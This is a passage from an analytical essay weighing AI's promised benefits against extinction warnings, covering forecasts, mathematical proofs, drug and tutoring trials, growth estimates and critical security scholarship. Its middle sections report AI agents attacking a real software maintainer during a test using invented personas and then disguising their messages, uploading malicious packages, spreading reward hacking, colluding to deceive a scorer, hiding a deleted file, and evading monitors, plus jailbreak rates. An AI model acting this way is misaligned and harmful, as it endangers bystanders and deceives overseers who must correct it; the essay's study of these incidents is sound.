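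Their expectations had changed quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an easier milestone, the automation of programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes. Even then, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

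The November forecast combines several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a date between July and September 2027. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, and an Anthropic graph of how much research the company has automated gives late 2027. The group's more elaborate model gives February 2027 when required to match METR's estimate of the current speed-up.

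This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods aren't independent. Several use figures from Anthropic, and METR's report influenced the forecasters more than any other evidence. Under their previous model, a speed-up as large as the one they now infer had less than a 4% chance. That is a good reason to abandon the old model, but also a reason to check the measurement. Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, though six weeks before METR's report Anthropic had itself estimated at least 1.5 times.

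The premise about AI's capabilities is therefore much better supported than when critics first called it science fiction. AI already matches strong experts on many problems in mathematics and programming. But the prediction that it will overtake the best experts in nearly everything by 2028 is extrapolated from about a year of faster progress, mostly on tasks with clear answers.

### Making discoveries

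On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Hardly anyone had expected a proof so soon. In August Scientific American had reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the problem was no closer to being solved. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050.

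Alpöge wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code ran without errors and proved that exact statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

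The proof is correct, but people don't yet understand it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge guided Claude for months, according to a Quanta Magazine account that Torres cites, so the proof shows what an expert and an AI can discover together. OpenAI's work in October came closer to discovery by AI alone, since most of those results came from a single prompt.

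That month OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), they covered 372 groups of results, from about 4,000 problems the company had tried. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of them. About half the manuscripts were unverified at release. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI checker that found significant mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints its developers examined. We can't infer an error rate for the rest from 11 papers, but these mistakes are a reason to trust a manuscript with a computer-checked proof more than one without.

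Even a valid proof may not prove what people think it does. OpenAI also gave a committee of experts a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object in four dimensions. The committee accepted it. But *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the work passed. The paper also reports that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier research. Proving existence is half of a famous prize problem. The other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the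 AI revolution* (November 2026).

Williams quotes Yudkowsky calling the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The proof can encourage people who hope for cures just as much as it worries people who fear extinction, because it supports their shared assumption that AI can become very capable. But Williams warns that this ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding.

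Mathematics is also an unusually easy field in which to turn ability into results. Dozens of volunteers could check 17 million lines of proof in a day, and the theorem was then finished. A biologist with an equally brilliant idea about Alzheimer's disease still has to test it in patients.

### Turning discoveries into products

Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone, so their work gives an early indication of how much extra activity leads to finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, so the extra releases may not have been worth much to users.

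A calculation shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 36 go to writing code and the rest to deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes programmers 2.8 times as fast at writing code, those 36 hours shrink to about 13 and the whole release takes about 77. The team can then produce about 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, the team could produce only about 56% more. As AI speeds up coding, the other steps take up a larger share of the time. If AI also speeds up reviewing and testing, the limit will rise.

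Drug developers have to wait to see how patients' bodies respond, and AI can't speed that up. Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, shows how far AI-assisted drug development had come by 2025. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* that year, doctors in China gave 71 patients a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but each group had only 17 or 18 patients, and the trial was mainly meant to test safety.

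Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, had got further. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported that the pill had succeeded in two large final-stage trials. Its designers relied heavily on simulations of molecular physics as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. Psoriasis patients already had several effective treatments.

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80 to 90% of molecules discovered with AI had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. This is well above the usual rate. About 40% had passed the second phase, which begins to test whether a drug works, but that rate is roughly normal and is based on only ten molecules. AI seems to have helped chemists design safer molecules, but it had not yet clearly helped them work out which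 biological processes to target, and a promise to end disease depends mostly on finding those targets. At the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any drug for which AI had found both the target and the molecule.

### In clinics and classrooms

One medical use of AI has passed a very large test. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to breast screening with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, so most scans needed only one radiologist and the riskiest needed two.

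Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often more dangerous, were 12% less common with AI, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, as ecancer reported in January 2026.

The trial showed a real benefit, but it did not measure whether fewer women died, and some of the extra cancers it found might never have caused harm. The benefit came from a specialised program, not from superintelligence or even a chatbot. Researchers began enrolling women in 2021, and the full results came in 2026. Even if a much better program appeared tomorrow, a similar trial would take years to show how it affected patients.

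AI tutors, which both Altman and Andreessen promise to every child, have had mixed results. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 point in different directions:

| Trial | What students received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Eight weeks with Google's Gemini tutor, led by teachers | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Tennessee, 18 middle schools | Khan Academy lessons with an AI tutor | Small gains, similar to those without the tutor |
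| A US university, 30 instructors | Access to an AI tutor within a course | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of a group of 100 to about 40th place, and a loss of 0.37 would move the same student to about 64th. Google DeepMind equated the gain with more than a year of typical progress in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026). The company was testing its own product, and students who were already stronger gained the most.

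*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) found that students in Tennessee seldom used the AI tutor, so making a tool widely available may change very little. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) compared sections of the same university course and found lower average grades with AI tutoring. Students may have let the tutor do work they would have learned from, but the lower average doesn't prove this.

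These trials differ in age group, length and what they measured, so averaging their results would mean little. The best result came where teachers led the sessions. If the teachers' role explains that result, spreading the benefit would take trained teachers as well as software, and this would be hardest in the places with the fewest teachers.

### Growth and who gets it

Economic growth is a rough measure of whether benefits are spreading beyond a few trials. The best-known forecasts differ widely. By mid-2024, economists at Goldman Sachs expected generative AI to raise American productivity by about 9% over ten years. Daron Acemoglu, who won that year's Nobel prize in economics, expected less than 1%.

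In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI could in principle do about 20% of work, measured by its value, but that companies would find it profitable to use AI for only 23% of that, or about 4.6% of all work, within a decade. He thought AI would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%, which gives an overall cost saving of about 0.66% (0.046 × 0.144).

Goldman Sachs assumed that AI would eventually automate about 25% of work. Its economists also counted gains that Acemoglu left out, such as displaced workers moving into new jobs. They did not use his formula, but putting their figures into it shows how much each assumption matters:

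| Share of work affected | Average cost saving on it | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% (Acemoglu) | 0.66% |
| 25% (Goldman Sachs) | 14.4% (Acemoglu) | 3.6% |
| 25% (Goldman Sachs) | 36% (needed to reach 9%) | 9% |

The share of work alone accounts for a more than fivefold difference. In *AI and Growth* (2024), the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into Acemoglu's formula and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year. The median was 0.68, or about 7% over a decade. In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected a gain of only 1.5% by 2035.

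None of these forecasts includes the explosive growth that some promoters expect. At 10% a year, the rate Jones used in his model, people would be about 2.6 times as rich after ten years. We can't use Acemoglu's formula to predict whether that will happen, because it works only for changes that leave most of the economy as it was. An economist who accepted the AI Futures Project's dates would have to start from a share of work far above 25%, then ask how fast companies could reorganise and how much the remaining human tasks would hold everything else back.

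Evidence since 2024 suggests that one of these assumptions should be raised and the other lowered. Acemoglu's 20% is probably much too low, because he took his estimates of what AI can do from studies of models that are now very old. But the small rise in software releases suggests that doing a task faster may save less than optimists assume.

Official productivity figures can't yet settle the dispute. American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, but it was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier, close to the long-run average. Quarterly figures fluctuate for many reasons. Building data centres also raises measured output, whether or not the AI they run turns out to be useful.

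Even a large rise in productivity wouldn't show that most people had gained, since an average can rise while many wages fall. This last step, from higher productivity to gains for most people, has the least evidence behind it. The Tennessee schools found that wide use didn't bring wide benefit, and the gains in Sierra Leone went mostly to students who were already ahead.

### Demonstrated, extrapolated and speculative benefits

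AI has proved important theorems, helped programmers write more code and helped radiologists find more cancers. Faster drug development, good tutoring for most children and several extra percentage points of productivity are extrapolations from what people have observed. People can check them within a few years using ordinary trials and statistics.

The largest promises are still speculative, though not in every sense of the word:

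| Sense of "speculative" | End of all disease | End of ageing | Abundance for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has observed it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No frequency gives its probability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can test it beforehand | No: one disease at a time | Partly: full results take decades | No: incomes and prices would show progress |
| It depends on a long chain | Yes | Yes | Yes, including how people share the gains |

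The mathematical results of 2026 strengthened the case for the early steps in each chain but did little for the later ones. If a promoter gave each of five steps a 50% chance and now considers the first two certain, the chance of the whole chain rises fourfold, from about 3% to 12.5%. Most of the remaining doubt concerns trials, delivery and distribution.

Of these promises, Amodei's suggestion that people might live to 150 would take the longest to confirm. If researchers gave a treatment to a group of sixty-year-olds today, they would have to wait ninety years to see whether anyone reached 150, though they could learn sooner whether it slows some of the damage that comes with age.

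## How much of the extinction argument has been shown?

For misalignment to kill everyone, AI must become better than people at most of what matters for gaining power. Some of these systems must have aims that nobody intended and act on them against people's wishes. People must then fail to notice this or correct the systems in time, and the damage must be beyond repair. The utopian promises also depend on the first step, the capability premise, which the results of 2026 made much more credible. Most of the new evidence specific to the warning concerns the middle steps and comes mainly from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

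Another route needs no unintended aims, because a person could deliberately use AI to kill as many people as possible.

### An attack during a test

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action on the real internet against people and organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

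In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by permitted means and guessed that its target used software from a public project. It submitted malicious code to that project, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer, a real developer, into accepting it. After an outsider warned that the code was malicious, the model edited its earlier messages to look harmless and tried again. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it continued until it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

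AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, staff had also ruled out the only intended solution by mistake. These conditions explain part of the behaviour, but agents went out of bounds even in some runs where the intended solution was possible.

Mythos 5 had described its victims as simulated. If it had good reason to think so, the attack was closer to a mistake than to disregard for people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the attack with a simulator in place of the internet. They added up to 16 notes to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four notes, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds,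 but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 notes. When they added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

The model's reasons for calling the maintainer fake were often poor. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported carrying on. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks, though they lacked detailed information about it.

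They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the attack was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in at most 1%. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its output correctly described the results it was getting as fabricated.

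Anthropic's newer models did much better. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 never did. But the possibility of being tested also came up much more often in their runs than in Mythos 5's, where it came up in only 2%. Better training may have made the newer models safer, or apparent signs of a test may have caused their good behavior. These experiments can't separate the two explanations.

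### Four more incidents

Anthropic examined four other incidents, all from cybersecurity tests in which it had told its models they had no internet access, although a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. One of those systems leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

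Anthropic first called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly wrote that the internet was simulated, but it later withdrew that judgement. When its researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. In the replays, Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In these cases, people failed to notice misbehaviour. Anthropic didn't find one incident from January 2026 until August, and its tests before release had not detected misalignment this severe. One kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. In Anthropic's tests, newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

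Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents and no attempt to evade oversight. AISI's case was worse in that respect because the agent disguised what it had done, but it too was trying to solve the exercise. Yudkowsky and Soares expect powerful systems to develop lasting goals of their own, and none of these incidents shows that. But even without such goals, a much more capable system could do enormous damage if it pursued an ordinary assignment with the same disregard for bystanders.

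How much the incidents should raise anyone's estimate of extinction depends on how surprising they would be if the danger were small. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that more capable systems will be dangerously misaligned. If incidents like these are three times as likely when that is true as when it is false, the estimate should rise to about 43%. If badly configured tests would produce them almost as often when it is false, making the ratio, say, 1.2, the estimate should rise only to about 23%. Both ratios are invented, but they show how a sceptic and a believer can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same incident.

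### Cheating that spreads

Most misbehaviour is less dramatic, such as reward hacking, in which an AI earns a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents from six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break an explicit rule by writing code just to satisfy the test. Among agents of one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when they could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

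Catching cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

This matters because a company might rely on agents to check each other. If three agents each have a 7% chance of cheating independently, all three will cheat about once in 3,000 cases (0.07³). But if the second and third each copy an accepted cheat 94% of the time, all three will cheat in about 6% of cases (0.07 × 0.94²).

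Other results were more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In teams where one agent had cheated, 61 of 80 agents also cheated when nobody objected, but only two did after two warnings from honest agents. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks with one faulty test, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in real companies. The experiments show that agents can fail together, but not that they conspire against people.

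OpenAI's agents came closer to that in July 2026, when they broke into another company's platform. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive an automatic scorer. Even in this case, the agents were still trying to get a better score on a test.

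Models differ a great deal in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan gave 20 models 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks, running each variant five times. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, and did not report it. These are some of the rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from Faisal:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
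|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Still, some of the most capable models cheated least, which counts against the idea that misbehaviour must grow with ability. AISI's scenarios give some reason to worry that misbehaviour might grow with ability. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not attack, their stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account, which a more capable model might overcome.

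Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not end it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and found that strict instructions cut cheating from 33% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under some of the warnings. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models in separate AISI tests cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

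### Help for a human attacker

Gray Swan also measures how often people can trick models into helping with weapons. Single attempts got past the safeguards on biological weapons 2.9% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time for Gemini 4 Neon. At 2.9%, someone who made 24 independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.971²⁴). Real attempts aren't independent, and companies can ban a user who keeps trying.

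Someone who gets an answer from a language model is also still far from having a weapon. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by the research organisation RAND in which teams posing as terrorists planned a biological attack. Using a language model made little appreciable difference to how viable their plans were. The result dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about today's models.

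Even a very deadly attack might not cause extinction. A disease would have to reach remote islands and isolated research stations, and defeat every quarantine and treatment. The tests don't measure whether one could. But the argument about misuse requires fewer new assumptions than the one about misalignment, because people who want to kill on a large scale already exist.

### What sceptics said was missing

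In November 2025 El Louadi compared the argument for extinction with the record of the previous three years. He looked for three things that he thought it required and found none of them. A year later the result is mixed:

| What he found missing | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sustained self-improvement without human direction | Partly observed: AI was speeding up research at the company that made it, but people still directed the work |
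| Autonomous strategic awareness | Observed in a limited form: agents recognised tests, disguised their actions and worked around obstacles, all to finish tasks that people had set |
| Lethal misalignment that nobody can fix | Not observed: none of these incidents is known to have killed anyone, and the newest models misbehaved less in tests |

Some of his supporting arguments were weak from the start. He noted that research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while annual gains on a well-known multiple-choice exam had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains have to shrink as models approach the maximum score of 100%. He also pointed out that AI had improved smoothly as companies used more computing power, but steady improvement can still make AI dangerous.

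The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and El Louadi thought that sixty years without one should make people more sceptical. For most of those years no computer could write a useful program, let alone redesign itself, so an explosion would almost certainly not have happened whether or not Good was right. The years since 2023 are a much better test, but there have been only a few of them.

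He was also reassured that models tend to flatter their users, which he took as a sign of deference. Their flattery is less reassuring after the incidents of 2026, because Mythos 5 sometimes ignored a plain instruction not to attack. His last item is still true, but by that standard the warning could be confirmed only when it was too late. Researchers can instead look for misalignment that is getting harder to fix.

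### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism has held up better because it depends less on claims about what AI can't do. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes intelligence from power, arguing that even a brilliant system can do little harm if people limit what it controls. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, and they expect more and more human work to consist of supervising it. They also doubt the utopian promises, because slow adoption would delay the benefits.

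In one well-known story about misalignment, a machine destroys the world because somebody told it to make as many paperclips as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system with so little common sense would fail at much smaller jobs first, so nobody would give it control of anything important. They would rely on familiar safeguards such as restricted access, audits and automatic cut-offs. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative because nobody knows whether the risk is above zero, though further research might settle the question. Meanwhile, they favour measures that make society more resilient, and they oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, which they think would create a single point of failure.

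The incidents of 2026 support them in one way. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, and in the worst of AISI's runs, alert people kept the malicious code out of the project. But the people running these tests knew the risks better than almost anyone and still left the safeguards off. AISI admits that it was too slow to revisit its decision to allow internet access as models improved, and says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

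In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with some of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within a few years. They still disagree, mainly about whether such AI is coming soon.

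### What experts say about both futures

Surveys rarely ask the same people about both very good and very bad outcomes. The main exception is a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Many of them took both possibilities seriously. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

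The year before, the Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For several months, specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) exchanged arguments about what might wipe out humanity by 2100. They barely changed each other's minds. AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

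Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a few years, so their record may not carry over to 2100. Both they and AI specialists also underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI specialists had put it at 8.6%.

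The institute has since set up a standing panel of several hundred experts. In the panel's first results, from November 2025, the median expert expected that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity or the car did in the last century. The panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came about a year later. These forecasters were too cautious about capability, which is a reason to take both the promises and the warnings more seriously, but we can't infer from this whether they were also wrong about control.

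The estimates of extinction depend heavily on how somebody asks the question:

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| Other AI researchers, 2023 | The same, caused by people's inability to control AI | 10% |
| Members of the public, giving a percentage | Human extinction by 2100, from any cause | 5% |
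| Members of the public, giving odds after seeing examples of rare events | Human extinction by 2100, from any cause | 1 in 15 million |

The researchers rated extinction from losing control of AI as more likely than extinction from AI by any cause, which is impossible because the second includes the first. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The public's answers differ by a factor of 750,000 depending on how the question was asked. People answering in percentages tend to choose a small round number, such as 1% or 5%, while people who have just read the odds of being struck by lightning have much smaller numbers in mind.

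People get better at estimating probabilities when they can find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. Nobody can practice this way with extinction. A researcher's 5% estimate is therefore decent evidence of worry, but poor evidence that the chance is 5% rather than 0.5%. Estimates of how likely AI is to end all disease would probably have the same weakness, but hardly anyone has asked for them.

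### Turning scenarios into estimates

Carpenter and colleagues propose a more disciplined method than asking for a single number. Under a US government programme that has helped insurers cover terrorism since 2002, officials describe an imaginary attack in detail, down to the street corner and the wind direction, and insurers estimate what they would have to pay. Carpenter and colleagues want teams to do this regularly for AI. One team would write detailed accounts of possible disasters, insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and costly each one was, and decision-makers would combine the results.

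In the simplest version, disasters of a given kind occur at random, and the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of disasters by time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected loss per year is the yearly rate of disasters multiplied by the average loss per disaster. If one kind of attack by an AI agent had a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $5 billion on average, the expected loss would be $100 million a year.

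The method is meant to correct both underestimates and overestimates of risk. People who rely only on past disasters leave out anything that hasn't happened yet, while those who rely only on vivid stories tend to overrate them. To guard against overrating, Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to work independently of the writers. An underwriter can ask how the agent in a story got the money, or why nobody cut the power.

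This method works best for disasters that insurers would survive. An underwriter who misjudges cyberattacks loses money and learns from it, but no one could collect on a policy against extinction, so underwriters could never learn from claims that they had set the wrong price. The method also can't show that the writers have thought of everything. It could still help estimate earlier steps in the warning, such as how much an agent could steal before somebody stopped it. Promoters could use the same method for a promised cure, with one team describing how AI would find it and another estimating the chance that each trial would succeed.

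### Demonstrated, extrapolated and speculative steps

The labels used for the benefits can also be applied to the warning, but several steps need more than one. A weak version of the step has happened, while extinction requires a much stronger one:

| Step | Demonstrated | Extrapolated | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches superhuman capability | Expert-level work in parts of mathematics and programming | The same in most fields | Abilities far beyond any person's in almost everything |
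| Some systems have unintended aims | Cheating and recklessness while doing a task | The same in more capable systems | Lasting goals that conflict with human ones |
| They act against people's wishes | Attacks on outsiders during tests | Attacks during ordinary use | A sustained attempt to take power |
| People fail to notice or correct them | Delays of days or months | Longer delays as models recognise tests | Permanent failure |
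| The result is irrecoverable | Nothing | Nothing | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Misuse: a person uses AI to kill everyone | Safeguards that sometimes fail | Deadlier attacks with AI's help | An attack that nobody survives |

The extinction argument needs the strong versions of its second and third steps, and the incidents make those only somewhat more probable. In a five-step chain with even odds at each step, treating those two steps as certain would wrongly make extinction seem four times as likely.

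The last step is the least supported, but researchers can test parts of it, such as whether an agent can earn money, copy itself to computers that its makers don't control, and survive attempts to remove it. In July 2026 AISI stopped all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm. That was enough because the agents were still running on AISI's own computers.

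## Do critical security scholars examine both kinds of future evenly?

Critical security scholars made much of the case against governing by mere possibility. All six objections apply at least partly to promises as well as warnings, but these scholars may or may not have applied them to promises.

An even-handed scholar would ask the same questions about both kinds of claim. If she asks who gains power when officials prepare for a disaster, she should also ask who gains it when they prepare for abundance. She would put comparable effort into each, because if she writes a book about one and a footnote about the other, she will find more faults in the first. She would also hold both to the same burden of proof, though she could still reach different conclusions.

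### Threat and promise before the AI boom

Amoore, who studied border software, also looked at what people hoped to gain from security. She argues that commercial opportunities and threats to the state increasingly reinforce each other. A company that can predict what shoppers will buy can offer similar methods to a border agency, and then build its business partly around the agency's fears. But the hope in this case is mostly for the seller's profit, which is a much smaller hope than ending disease.

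The social theorist Melinda Cooper came closer to weighing a large promise against a large threat in *Life as Surplus* (2008), her book on biotechnology. In 1972 *The Limits to Growth* had warned that shortages and pollution would end economic growth. Cooper describes how the biotechnology industry then grew around the opposite hope, that engineered life could overcome such limits, and how investors funded products that did not yet exist. She also examines American preparations for bioterrorism and new epidemics, which likewise depended on events nobody could predict. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion to buy drugs and vaccines against biological attacks, so a company could sell the same science as a route to new cures and as a defence.

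Cooper asks how money comes to depend on an imagined future, whether hoped for or feared. She is less interested in whether the promised cures would work. Some eventually did, including the first gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease, which regulators approved in 2023. A promise can therefore drive financial speculation for decades and still partly come true.

Marieke de Goede, a political scientist, has studied speculation in both finance and security. *Virtue, Fortune, and Faith* (2005) traces how financiers persuaded the public that speculating was respectable and different from gambling. *Speculative Security* (2012) examines the hunt for terrorists' money, in which banks and officials act on suspicious payments before anyone has committed an attack. A trader who buys wheat for delivery next year and an official who freezes a bank account both act on what might happen, but the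 trader risks his own money, while the official's mistake harms the account's owner.

Aradau and van Munster's book on catastrophe includes a chapter on insurance. Insurance connects a feared future to a hoped-for one, because a developer who can insure a skyscraper against terrorism can also borrow the money to build it. The hope here is only that business will carry on as usual.

Security scholars therefore had ways to study promises long before the AI boom, but except in Cooper's book, they mostly studied hope when it was tied to a threat.

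### What securitisation theory leaves out

Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others developed in the 1990s, is about threats, so it is of little use for analysing promises of a cure. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used it to study American texts about AI, looking for the language of threat and risk. They would have found little to record in a speech that promised abundance and named no enemy.

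Heikki Patomäki, a scholar of world politics, complained in a 2015 article that the theory leaves out both future dangers and structural transformation. Leaving out future dangers matters because a scholar who studies only how politicians talk about a danger cannot tell us whether it is real. Leaving out structural transformation makes it hard to describe lasting improvement. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, then built institutions that have made another almost unthinkable. Neither emergency measures nor a return to ordinary politics describes that change very well.

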